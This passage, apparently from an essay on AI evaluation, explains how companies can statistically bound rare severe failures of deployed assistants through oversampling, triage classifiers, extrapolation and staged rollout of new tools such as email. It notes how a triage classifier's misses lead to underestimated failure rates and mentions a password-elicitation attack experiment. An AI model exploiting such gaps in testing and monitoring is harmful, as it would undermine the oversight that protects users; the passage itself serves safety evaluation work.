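### Testing risky task groups more heavily

A company with a real usage log can instead oversample the conversations where it expects failures and weight the results by those conversations' share of use, as in the medicine example. If all severe failures occur in one task group that makes up 0.1% of use, this takes a thousandth as many tests as random sampling.

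This saving depends on the other 99.9% of conversations being safe. Suppose the company doesn't know that, divides a million tests equally between the risky group and everything else, and sees no failures. By Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, the upper bound is

3 × 0.999/500,000 = 6 failures per million

which is twice the bound from a million random conversations. The heavier testing shows that the risky group causes at most about 0.6 failures a day at our hypothetical service, but the rest could now cause 600. If the company knows nothing about where failures occur, it gets the lowest bound by testing each group in proportion to its use.

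The company therefore needs some other reason to trust the remaining conversations. Permissions can supply one, because an agent can't delete a customer's files in a session without access to them. For that failure, the company needs to test only sessions with access. A classifier that picks out risky conversations is a weaker basis for trust, because any it misses end up in the lightly tested remainder. If it recognises 80% of risky conversations, and the rest fail just as often, the estimated failure rate will be a fifth too low. The error will be larger if the model fails more often on the conversations the classifier misses.

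Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test, which is a practical objection to any method that seeks out failures. Extrapolation avoids much of this danger because it can use scores on inputs that have not yet led to a failure.

### Inputs that only a new tool creates

Oversampling and extrapolation both start from a sample that contains the relevant kind of input. Suppose a company gives its assistant the ability to send emails, and people use it in 0.1% of conversations. Logs from before the change contain no such conversations, so they are consistent with any error rate, from no emails going to the wrong person to all of them. At 100 million conversations a day, that is a range of 0 to 100,000 failures a day. A line fitted to the highest scores in those logs would extrapolate only to other conversations without the tool, and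 collecting another billion of them would not narrow the range.

A small change in use can therefore matter a lot. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by two standard measures of distance and still have very different worst cases, if the number of uses is large enough. In their password experiment, they drew the test prompts only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts from the other kinds, and the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Their training method corrected for this, but it needed examples from the deployment distribution, which a company doesn't have before anyone has used its tool.

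Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution wide enough to give some probability, however small, to every input a model could meet after release. An assessor could then estimate whether the model would ever do something catastrophic on those inputs, though the resulting probability would not predict how often this happens in use. If the model has an email tool, the distribution would also have to cover all the messages, attachments and error reports that the tool could return.

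Otherwise, the company has to collect data from real use. It could release the tool to 1% of users first, which would give about 1,000 email conversations a day. After a day without failures, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below 0.3%, or 300 failures a day after a full release. After a month without failures, the bound would be 10 a day. These bounds hold only if the conversations are independent and the first users resemble later ones, though people who try a new feature early may use it differently.

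Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment and updating the forecast as queries arrive. This could warn the company before the first failure if the new conversations already include the kind of request that will eventually cause it.
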